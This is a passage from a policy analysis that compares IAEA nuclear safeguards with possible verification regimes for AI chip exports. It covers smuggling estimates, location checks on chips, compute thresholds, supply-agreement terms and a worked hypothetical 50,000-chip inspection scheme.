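The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how useful it could be for inspectors to count chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, though Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none went to China. An IAEA inspector who found a similar gap in nuclear material could require the state to explain it. Megaspeed did not have to report its stock to a comparable inspectorate, and the public learned of the gap from journalists.

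Customs records offer a rougher check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, since two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. The IAEA makes a similar comparison under the Additional Protocol.

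A register of chips could start at the factory, because the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023. No part of nuclear supply is that concentrated today. But CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, mostly outside the United States. Chips are also small and easy to sell. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases ranges from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting about $2.5 billion worth. Restricted AI chips have many buyers, while plutonium, though also portable, has very few. It is legal to sell the chips inside China, where a 2024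 *Wall Street Journal* investigation found more than 70 distributors.

Chips are easy to count, but this strengthens the bargain only if someone keeps a register up to date through every resale. That would mean tracking millions of items through private hands, whereas the IAEA mostly deals with a limited number of fixed sites. This is less of a problem for the largest buyers, which keep their chips in a few big buildings.

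### Which inspection tools carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state and looks for an equivalent of each for AI models and computing hardware. The tools draw on what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news and satellite pictures. Krawec judges each tool by how complex it would be to build, whether governments would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. Three worked examples get different ratings:

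- **High:** a public database of news, company announcements, research papers and shipping information about AI. The IAEA's own version collects new items twice a day, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking them.
- **Medium:** voluntary reports from AI developers, for instance on misuse or outside audits. Developers already publish some information about each model, and may publish more to avoid stricter laws.
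- **Low:** an itemised list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the inventories of nuclear material that plant operators submit.

Krawec gives the low rating because no international body has the authority to demand a list of chips, although making one is technically simple. An exporting government could partly remove this political obstacle by making the list a condition of its licences. That would not create an international inspectorate, but the United States inspected its nuclear customers itself before the IAEA took over.

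These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not trial results. They also measure how easily someone could set up a tool, not how much it would detect. A public database needs nobody's consent, but it would miss whatever a developer kept quiet. Krawec recognises this and attributes the IAEA's success to comparing several sources that can contradict one another. For AI there is plenty of public information to compare, but very little that companies must declare and almost nothing that inspectors have measured.

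### Chips that can report their own location

Unlike plutonium, an AI chip can respond to an inspector's message, and this is the most promising technical difference for enforcing a condition of supply. CSET's September 2026 report on tracking AI chips is the most careful test of the idea. It compares physical inspections, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software, and ways of locating a chip remotely. To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

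Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, explains in Tavenner's (2026) interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and timed messages passed. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Satellite positioning, for example, fails because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach inside data centres, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

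Timed messages are harder to fake because a reply cannot travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a server in Singapore cannot get a reply from a chip in Shenzhen in less than about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that a long delay would leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which could alert regulators. The method works only if the right chip is answering, and a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine reply in its place.

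The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, each time estimating the cost of a method and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages. This is strong evidence for comparing the two methods, but the number of diverted chips in each scenario is an assumption, because nobody knows the real one. Feldgoise also says that the checks could deter some smuggling but that the amount is "unknowable", and the IAEA admits the same about safeguards.

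IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank that favours the method, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The estimates probably differ because CSET's preferred system also needs inspectors to follow up leads and an independent operator for the servers. CSET wants BIS to certify that operator to avoid conflicts of interest, so the job could not be left entirely to Nvidia. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, because otherwise nobody could tell from a chip's verified location whether it was in the wrong place.

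Some designers would have neighbouring machines confirm one another's presence. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes one supporter as saying that a smuggler would then have to move the whole neighbourhood. This should detect the theft of a few servers, but it would be weaker against an owner who moves all the machines together.

Location checks don't show who is using a chip. A Malaysian data centre could pass every check while renting all its capacity to a Chinese company. The checks therefore help enforce a condition on where chips may go, but do very little to enforce one on who may use them.

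### What 12 million TPP measures

The threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule is the closest thing chips have to the IAEA's significant quantity. For serving Chinese and certain other customers, it is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

The newer B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, judging by the conversions in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases. That gives it a TPP of roughly 39,500, so the threshold equals

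12,000,000 ÷ 39,500 ≈ 300 B200s.

One way to judge the figure is to ask what 760 H100s could do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If a training run achieves 40 percent of each H100's full speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the whole group performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second, and

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 385 days.

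A data centre at the American threshold would thus need just over a year to train a model that reaches the European threshold, and one with half as many chips would need about two years. Extra time cannot make up for a shortage of nuclear material in this way, because half the plutonium needed for a bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

The significant quantity has a physical basis that the chip threshold lacks. Computing power becomes gradually more useful as it increases, and there is no amount below which it is harmless. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, so the position of any fixed threshold relative to those models soon changes.

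What counts towards the 12 million TPP threshold also depends on who the customer is and how the sites are connected. A German company could rent 10,000 H100s in the same building, and none would count. A Chinese company could rent 700 at each of ten sites and stay below the threshold, as long as the sites were not "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.

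An inspector who finds 760 H100s missing learns little about what the new owner can do, whereas 8 kg of missing plutonium may be enough for a bomb. A defender of the rule could answer that the IAEA's figure also reflects what member states will pay for, not just physics. As an administrative line that spares small customers paperwork, 12 million TPP still seems reasonable.

### How long the supplier keeps its hold

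A power reactor can run for 60 years but usually needs fresh fuel every one to two years. A supplier that withholds fuel can therefore shut down a plant that cost the buyer billions, unless the buyer finds another source. AI chips need no refuelling, so if the United States cuts off a customer, the chips already in its data centre keep working. The customer loses only future purchases, support and repairs.

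In the compliance test, this reduces what a buyer loses after being caught. A buyer that plans to cheat can also wait for a large delivery first. The bargain is therefore weaker than one based on reactor fuel, at least in the short run.

However, chips lose their competitive value much faster than reactors. Suppose a customer owns enough chips today to match the world's largest training run. If the largest runs keep doubling in size every six months, those chips will be enough for only a sixteenth of the largest run after two years, and a sixty-fourth after three. A company competing with the best AI developers must therefore keep buying chips from its supplier. This is the strongest argument that chips give suppliers more leverage than their durability suggests.

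A threat to withhold the next generation of chips works best on commercial buyers, especially the companies that do the most advanced work. It is weak against a state that already has enough computing power for a particular purpose. A government that wants a system to sort intercepted messages, for example, may need a fixed capability rather than the most advanced one, and better algorithms can make its old chips more useful each year.

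Supplying reactor fuel does not give an exporter full control over the buyer. India found another supplier for its Tarapur reactors, and the United States hesitated to stop deliveries because doing so might have ended India's safeguards obligations there. A chip exporter has no comparable 30-year duty to keep supplying, so it can more easily stop when a buyer breaks the terms.

### What a refused buyer can get instead

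American chip designers have fewer serious rivals than American reactor companies, which compete with vendors in Russia, China, France and South Korea. Epoch AI's study gives a rough idea of the difference. Its figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s through legal imports and its own production. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American limits, accounts for about 220,000 of these. China had also bought other foreign chips legally, so its own production must have been less than the remaining million or so.

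The world's total was about 22 million H100-equivalents by the same estimates, so Chinese chips made up less than about 5 percent. Nearly all the rest were American designs, including those of Google and Amazon. These are rough figures for computing power already installed, and China's share of new production may be higher. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. With so few chips for its own companies, China probably cannot yet supply a large foreign buyer that rejects American terms, which strengthens the bargain with countries such as Malaysia or Brazil.

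Smuggling is China's largest way around the controls on physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's computing power. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers made two separate estimates and combined them:

- They listed public allegations of diversion, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated ones, and then scaled it up for cases nobody had caught. This gave 530,000.
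- They multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, and added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gave 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring, but both contain large guesses. For the first, the researchers assumed that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, a figure influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. They say the evidence cannot rule out 10 or 80 percent. By comparison, before the 2025 attacks the IAEA could state Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. That stock included only what Iran had chosen to reveal, but chips abroad don't have even a declared figure.

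The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the figure higher, finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be around a million chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip including its share of cooling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traces active routes through Southeast Asia and purchases by universities.

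Renting chips remotely had no counterpart in the nuclear trade. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use advanced chips in Malaysia over the internet without owning or moving them, whereas a state cannot enrich uranium that way. There is no public count of how many chips a Chinese company could reach like this. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the new rule, which suggests that the amount of rented computing was large. It also expects that Chinese developers may now train models at home and run them abroad.

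Renting could also make supply easier to control. The owner of a rented chip can end access within minutes, whereas a supplier permanently loses control of a smuggled chip. Banning rentals gives Chinese companies more reason to smuggle, so a licensed rental service with good records might allow more oversight than a ban. But the supplier would be helping Chinese developers build the systems that the controls aim to prevent, and might not be able to tell from the records.

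China's government complicates matters by limiting legal chip purchases. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission that Beijing apparently favours domestic chips even if this causes shortages, and may fear that a foreign supplier would cut it off in a crisis. In November, *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so this stock would nearly equal Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025.

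The Chinese government hesitates over ordinary American chips, so it would probably refuse ones that report to an American server. Iran similarly became wary of relying on foreign fuel. Chinese companies are clearly more willing to buy American chips, since several large internet firms have each obtained about 10,000 H200s and others have paid smugglers. A supplier might therefore find willing Chinese customers whose government would not let them accept its terms.

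### Companies as buyers

Nuclear suppliers negotiate with governments, while AI chip exporters also sell to companies. If a company breaks its export conditions, its owners can dissolve it and order more chips through a new one, which a state cannot do. The company may also hide its owners from the start.

Suppliers could ship to Megaspeed without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean. In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. About three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed moved to a newly formed company in Singapore, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, but then obtained a commitment from the Chinese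 company Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, but he did not say how many it had received. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) also identified at least two Chinese-owned customers in California, and McGuire notes that the export rules do not prohibit such sales inside the United States.

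Khan's network used front companies too, but it still needed a government that wanted centrifuges. Commercial demand for chips is far wider, so there are many more buyers to investigate. This weakens the bargain, but companies are easier to punish in one respect, because it doesn't take a vote in the UN Security Council. They can lose their financing and licences, and their staff can be prosecuted. An honest cloud company has no national pride at stake and may accept inspection as a normal part of doing business, whereas no argument about Article IV of the NPT would have persuaded Brazil to see it that way.

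A company will not easily accept an inspector who learns its business secrets. Anyone can know how much electricity a power station makes, but an AI developer's product is the result of its computations, and competitors could infer from a list of its chips how large a model it plans to train. Krawec therefore suggests that developers submit hardware lists in confidence, as states do with their nuclear declarations.

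Confidentiality is harder to protect in checks on how chips are used. IAEA inspectors can protect a secret process by measuring only the material that enters and leaves it. A computation's input is the customer's data and its output may be the model, so monitoring them could expose what the company wants to keep secret. Timed messages avoid this problem because they reveal only a chip's rough location.

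Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work uses. They use these records for billing, without reading the customer's data. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today. It covers only one provider at a time and misses companies that run their own chips. Customers also chose the provider that holds these records, and might object to sharing them with a foreign government that has its own AI companies to protect.

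## Terms a chip supply agreement could take from nuclear practice

A chip supply agreement would have to settle mostly the same questions as one for reactors: what the buyer may do with the goods, who checks, for how long, and what happens after a breach. American 123 agreements already contain answers to these questions. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists the nine conditions that US law requires in agreements with states without nuclear weapons. Some would suit chips well, while others assume a product that the buyer cannot copy or rent out over the internet.

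### Use, resale and security

A nuclear buyer promises not to use its imports in an explosive device or for any other military purpose. A chip buyer could make the same promise, but it would be hard to judge whether the buyer had kept it, because armies use AI to translate documents and schedule repairs as well as to choose targets. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an AI model that looks for flaws in a computer system helps defenders as much as attackers. A promise about specific acts, such as not serving listed companies or not starting a very large training run without notice, would be easier to judge.

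A duty to give notice before training an AI model has a nuclear parallel, since buyers of American nuclear material need US approval before they enrich or reprocess it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company providing the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible. It would work less well for developers that own their chips, and all developers would dislike revealing their plans.

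Nuclear buyers also need consent before they transfer what they were supplied. A chip agreement would have to treat renting out a large block of chips as a transfer, since location checks do not show who is using a chip. Buyers would object to waiting for permission each time, and lenders that accept chips as collateral would want to be able to seize and sell them. The supplier could meet both objections by approving a list of customers and resellers at the start, much as the United States in 1988 gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing.

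Security standards are the easiest term to carry over, because the buyer also loses if someone steals its chips or models. Auditors can check locks, access records and network defences without seeing what the chips compute. Buyers would mainly object to the cost, and to any ban on Chinese equipment.

### Duration, return and suspension

Safeguards on goods supplied under a 123 agreement never expire. For chips, permanent inspection would soon cost more than the hardware was worth, but with a fixed end date, a dishonest buyer would know how long to wait. A better rule would keep the duty to accept inspections in force until the chip is verifiably destroyed, with fewer visits as it ages. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would also stop owners from reporting working chips as broken. The duty would have to pass to each new owner, since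 the company that bought the chips could dissolve.

The American right to demand the return of nuclear goods also covers weapons-usable material "produced through the use" of them, according to Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014). Chips are easier to return than a reactor, but the owner still has to hand them over and the host government has to let them leave. For chips, the equivalent of that material is a trained AI model, and returning it achieves nothing if the owner has kept a copy.

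A supplier that could switch chips off would not need the right to take them back. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could block the chip unless its owner held a current licence. The chip would need regular licence renewals, somewhat as a reactor needs fuel. This requirement would also provoke the strongest objections. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a warning that a remote off-switch could put off even allied buyers. Gomes would require several parties to sign any order to disable chips, and would keep a record for independent auditors. Petrie and colleagues admit that several technical problems remain, so an agreement signed now could not rely on the enclosure.

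Stopping further deliveries needs no new technology and no help from the buyer. US law already requires it for certain nuclear breaches. Chip buyers would worry more about losing deliveries over an unrelated dispute than over a breach. They would want the agreement to list the only grounds for suspension and to give them a chance to explain before one takes effect. A 123 agreement is a poor model for these protections, because it guarantees no deliveries and each export needs its own licence.

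### Only the supplied chips, or every chip in the country

If inspectors check only imported chips, a buyer can do unchecked work on its other hardware. Suppose a country has 10,000 older chips that no outsider monitors, and 6,000 of them serve banks and hospitals. It imports 50,000 chips under inspection and moves the banks and hospitals onto those. Its security services can now use all 10,000 older chips, and inspectors will find nothing wrong with the new ones. Similarly, importing uranium for inspected civilian reactors left more of India's own uranium available for weapons.

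This gap may be smaller for chips than it was for uranium. India could mine uranium and build its own reactors, but very few countries can make advanced chips. If a supplier required inspections as a condition of every new export, they would cover most of a typical importer's new computing power without inspecting the whole country. Gomes makes a related argument that old hardware becomes a smaller share of the total as governed chips spread.

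The arithmetic supports only part of that argument. If a country with 20,000 unchecked H100s buys 50,000 checked ones, the unchecked chips provide 29 percent of its computing power. If it then adds 50,000 checked B200s, each about 2.5 times as powerful, the share drops to 10 percent. But the unchecked chips, running at 40 percent of full speed, could still train a model with 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for systemic risk, in about 15 days. Their falling share is reassuring if the supplier worries about who leads in AI, but not if it worries about a particular dangerous capability.

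Whole-country coverage would close more of the gap. As Aarne and Petrie describe it, governments would first agree on which chips count, then use manufacturers' records to take a census of those already sold. They would register chips, data centres and chip factories, and inspectors would visit at random to look for unregistered clusters. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find most of the chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own them. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, since a state or large company that bought enough of them to matter would attract attention.

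They also accept that nobody could prove a government had no secret data centre. A state might secretly divert chips to one and blame smugglers for the loss. That excuse is believable only if smugglers really do take chips fairly often, so action against ordinary smuggling would also make cheating by states easier to notice.

Military computing is harder to cover. States without nuclear weapons have promised in the NPT not to build any, so inspectors can count all their peaceful nuclear material without intruding on a lawful weapons programme. No comparable treaty stops armies from using AI. An agreement covering a whole country would have to either open lawful military and intelligence data centres to foreign inspectors or exempt them, and exempting them would leave a gap where suppliers have most reason to worry. Many governments would accept inspectors at a commercial data centre but not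 at one run by an intelligence agency.

Under the joining test, a supplier that demands too much inspection may get none. Suppose chips are worth 100 to a buyer and its outside option is worth 70. The buyer will accept inspections only if their burden is below 30 on the same scale. If inspecting the imported chips is a burden of 10 and inspecting the whole country is a burden of 40, the buyer will accept the first but refuse the second. If its outside option were worth 50, it would accept either. Suppliers are therefore more likely to get broad coverage while China has few chips to export as an alternative.

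Other arrangements would cover more than the imported chips but less than the whole country. Under a rule like Britain's "contamination" proposal of 1975, one supplied chip could bring a whole data centre under inspection, or every data centre its owner runs. Some American rules already extend beyond the single item. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 remote-access rule still covers an American chip after someone has built it into a foreign product. The Saudi nuclear agreement takes a similar approach with its covered sites.

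For a commercial buyer, checking all the machines the company runs seems to be the best compromise. It prevents the company from moving a suspicious customer to unchecked machines in the next hall, and it places no obligations on the army. The government could still use a different company, so it should also have to list the country's large civilian data centres, without opening them all to inspection.

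Such a list would help outsiders who have no right of entry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. A satellite picture of a large data centre proves little by itself, but if the building is missing from the list, inspectors can ask why it was left out.

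The US government has considered demanding more from larger buyers. Under a draft rule from March 2026, they would have needed clearance before applying for a licence and might have had to disclose their business models or allow visits by American officials, according to RANE's *White House Weighs Regulations Restricting AI Chip Shipments Abroad* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce cites Bloomberg's report that purchases of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would have faced a fairly light review. The host government would have had to take part only if one company had more than 200,000 of them in the country. A company buying 50,000 might therefore have had to accept visits without its government having to promise anything. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March.

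### Who would do the checking

The American government has the most power over buyers because it issues the licences. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme already checks arms buyers before licensing, before shipment and after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting it to chips. But Avellar describes BIS as short of money and modern technology in July 2026, and doubts that even the $450 million requested for the next financial year would fully solve the problem. Buyers would also object to inspectors from a government whose companies compete with them.

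Nvidia could check more chips at a lower cost, since it designs them and already runs location software. The Chip Security Act would accept company attestations as one way of tracking chips, according to Newsroom America. But a manufacturer may lose a customer each time it reports one, and Nvidia certified Megaspeed, the Singapore company later accused of diverting chips. Avellar also suggests independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no such accreditation system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid the auditors, they would have a similar but milder conflict of interest, which BIS could reduce by assigning auditors itself.

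Gomes proposes regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, to check compliance and handle disputes so that buyers would not depend entirely on inspectors from rich countries. The idea fits the November 2026 rule well, because four of the five countries the rule singles out for diversion risk belong to ASEAN and the fifth, Brazil, belongs to Mercosur.

ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil, is a less encouraging precedent for Malaysia and Thailand than it looks. Argentina and Brazil founded it because each wanted to know what the other was doing, but Malaysia and Thailand have little reason to fear each other's data centres. Both also profit from hosting data centres, which gives a joint inspectorate a reason to be lenient. A regional body would be more credible if its inspectors worked alongside outsiders, as ABACC's do with the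 IAEA.

### The case for and against an "IAEA for AI"

A worldwide agency would be easier for buyers to accept than American officials, and third countries would give its findings more weight. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA's technical reports gave governments valuable information during the Iran dispute, when they had little reason to trust one another. An AI agency could also set safety standards and coordinate the response to an emergency.

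Wasil's main doubt is about enforcement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has broadly similar duties to the IAEA and can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. Governments also founded the IAEA after seeing what atomic bombs could do, whereas experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

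Enforcement is less of a problem for an export agreement than for a global treaty. If an agency reported 2,000 chips missing, the supplier could stop deliveries the next day without a Security Council vote. Buyers would have neutral inspectors, but the supplier would still decide the penalty. Creating the agency would probably take years, and many of the chips in the first agreements would be out of date by then.

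Gomes would combine such an agency with checks built into the hardware. Governments would negotiate the standards, chips would produce signed records, and inspectors would step in when someone disputed the results. The records and declarations would cover the computing used to train a model, its type and size, the safety tests completed, and limits on where and how the developer would deploy it. A missed report, an unusual pattern of computing or a credible tip would lead to closer scrutiny. Penalties would start with extra monitoring, followed by loss of certification and then referral to an enforcement body and coordinated export controls.

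This would let a developer prove that it had kept to a limit without revealing its model, so it answers the buyer's objection about secrecy better than ordinary inspection. But Gomes concedes that proving total training compute and a model's design at scale is still a research problem. The UN board reports that expert estimates for hardware checks between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Rival governments would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if governments could not agree on one design, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results.

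### A hypothetical agreement for 50,000 chips

Under an agreement using only methods that already work, a cloud company in a mid-sized country might buy 50,000 accelerators, each about as powerful as an H100, which equals the Diffusion Rule's basic limit for a whole country. The supplier would ship 12,500 every six months. The order size and shipping schedule are illustrative. The company's government would also sign the agreement. Accredited auditors and staff from a regional body would inspect together, and an independent operator would run the servers for location checks.

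The company and its government declare:

- The serial number and position of each supplied chip within a week of installation.
- All other AI accelerators the company owns, whoever made them.
- Every civilian data centre in the country that can draw more than 10 megawatts.
- Any customer renting more than 500 chips, and its ultimate owner.
- Any training run expected to exceed 10²⁵ operations, 30 days beforehand.

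Location checks run daily. Every three months inspectors give 24 hours' notice, choose 300 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a share m of the chips is missing, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − m)³⁰⁰.

If 760 chips are missing, about the number that reaches the 12 million TPP threshold, m is 1.52 percent and the sample has a 99 percent chance of revealing the theft. If only 50 are missing, the chance falls to 26 percent, so the daily location checks have to catch the thefts that the sample misses.

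| What the checks find | What follows |
|---|---|
| A chip does not answer for a week | The company explains within 14 days and shows any broken chip |
| More than 50 chips remain unexplained | Inspectors return within 48 hours and the next delivery waits |
| More than 760 remain unexplained, or the company refuses entry | Deliveries stop, the company forfeits a deposit and the supplier can demand the chips back |
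| Evidence of an unlisted large data centre | Inspectors ask to visit within 48 hours, and a refusal stops deliveries |

In return, the company gets a licence for all four deliveries when it signs, and advance consent to rent chips to listed customers. If it complies, it can buy the next generation of chips on the same terms. After two years without a serious discrepancy, inspectors visit half as often.

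A company needs the promise of later chips to keep complying. Suppose it is due four deliveries worth 25 each, diverting some chips would gain it 15, and inspectors would catch it 90 percent of the time. After the first delivery it has 75 left to lose, so its expected loss from cheating is 67.5, far more than the gain. After the last delivery there is nothing left to suspend. If it would forfeit only a deposit worth 10, its expected loss would be 9, and it would gain more by cheating. If it would also lose access to the next generation of chips, worth another 20, the expected loss rises to 27 and the company complies.

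### Would it have caught Iran?

An importer supplied with 50,000 chips could keep them all in place and install 20,000 smuggled or Chinese ones in a hidden data centre, much as Iran tested centrifuges at an undeclared workshop. Checks on serial numbers and locations would not detect the hidden chips, because no supplied chip would be missing.

The hidden centre would need around 30 megawatts, so the government should have listed it. A satellite image, electricity records or an employee might reveal the omission. The agreement could encourage employees to report it by paying them a share of any penalty. Wasil and colleagues note that the American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions. Inspectors could then ask to enter the building. If they were refused, the supplier could respond at once, whereas the IAEA's Board took more than three years after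 the exposure of Natanz to report Iran to the Security Council.

The design therefore does better than Iran's safeguards once someone has found the building, but it is only slightly better at finding it. A site with 5,000 chips would need about 7.5 megawatts, which is below the limit, so it would not have to be on the list. A military site would be exempt whatever its size. Lowering the limit to 5 megawatts would cover the 5,000-chip site, but it would also cover more ordinary businesses and give the buyer another reason to refuse.

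If the importer switched off the location checks, much as Iran removed monitoring equipment in 2022, the supplier would still have the serial number of every chip it had shipped, but not those of the 20,000 chips that came from elsewhere.
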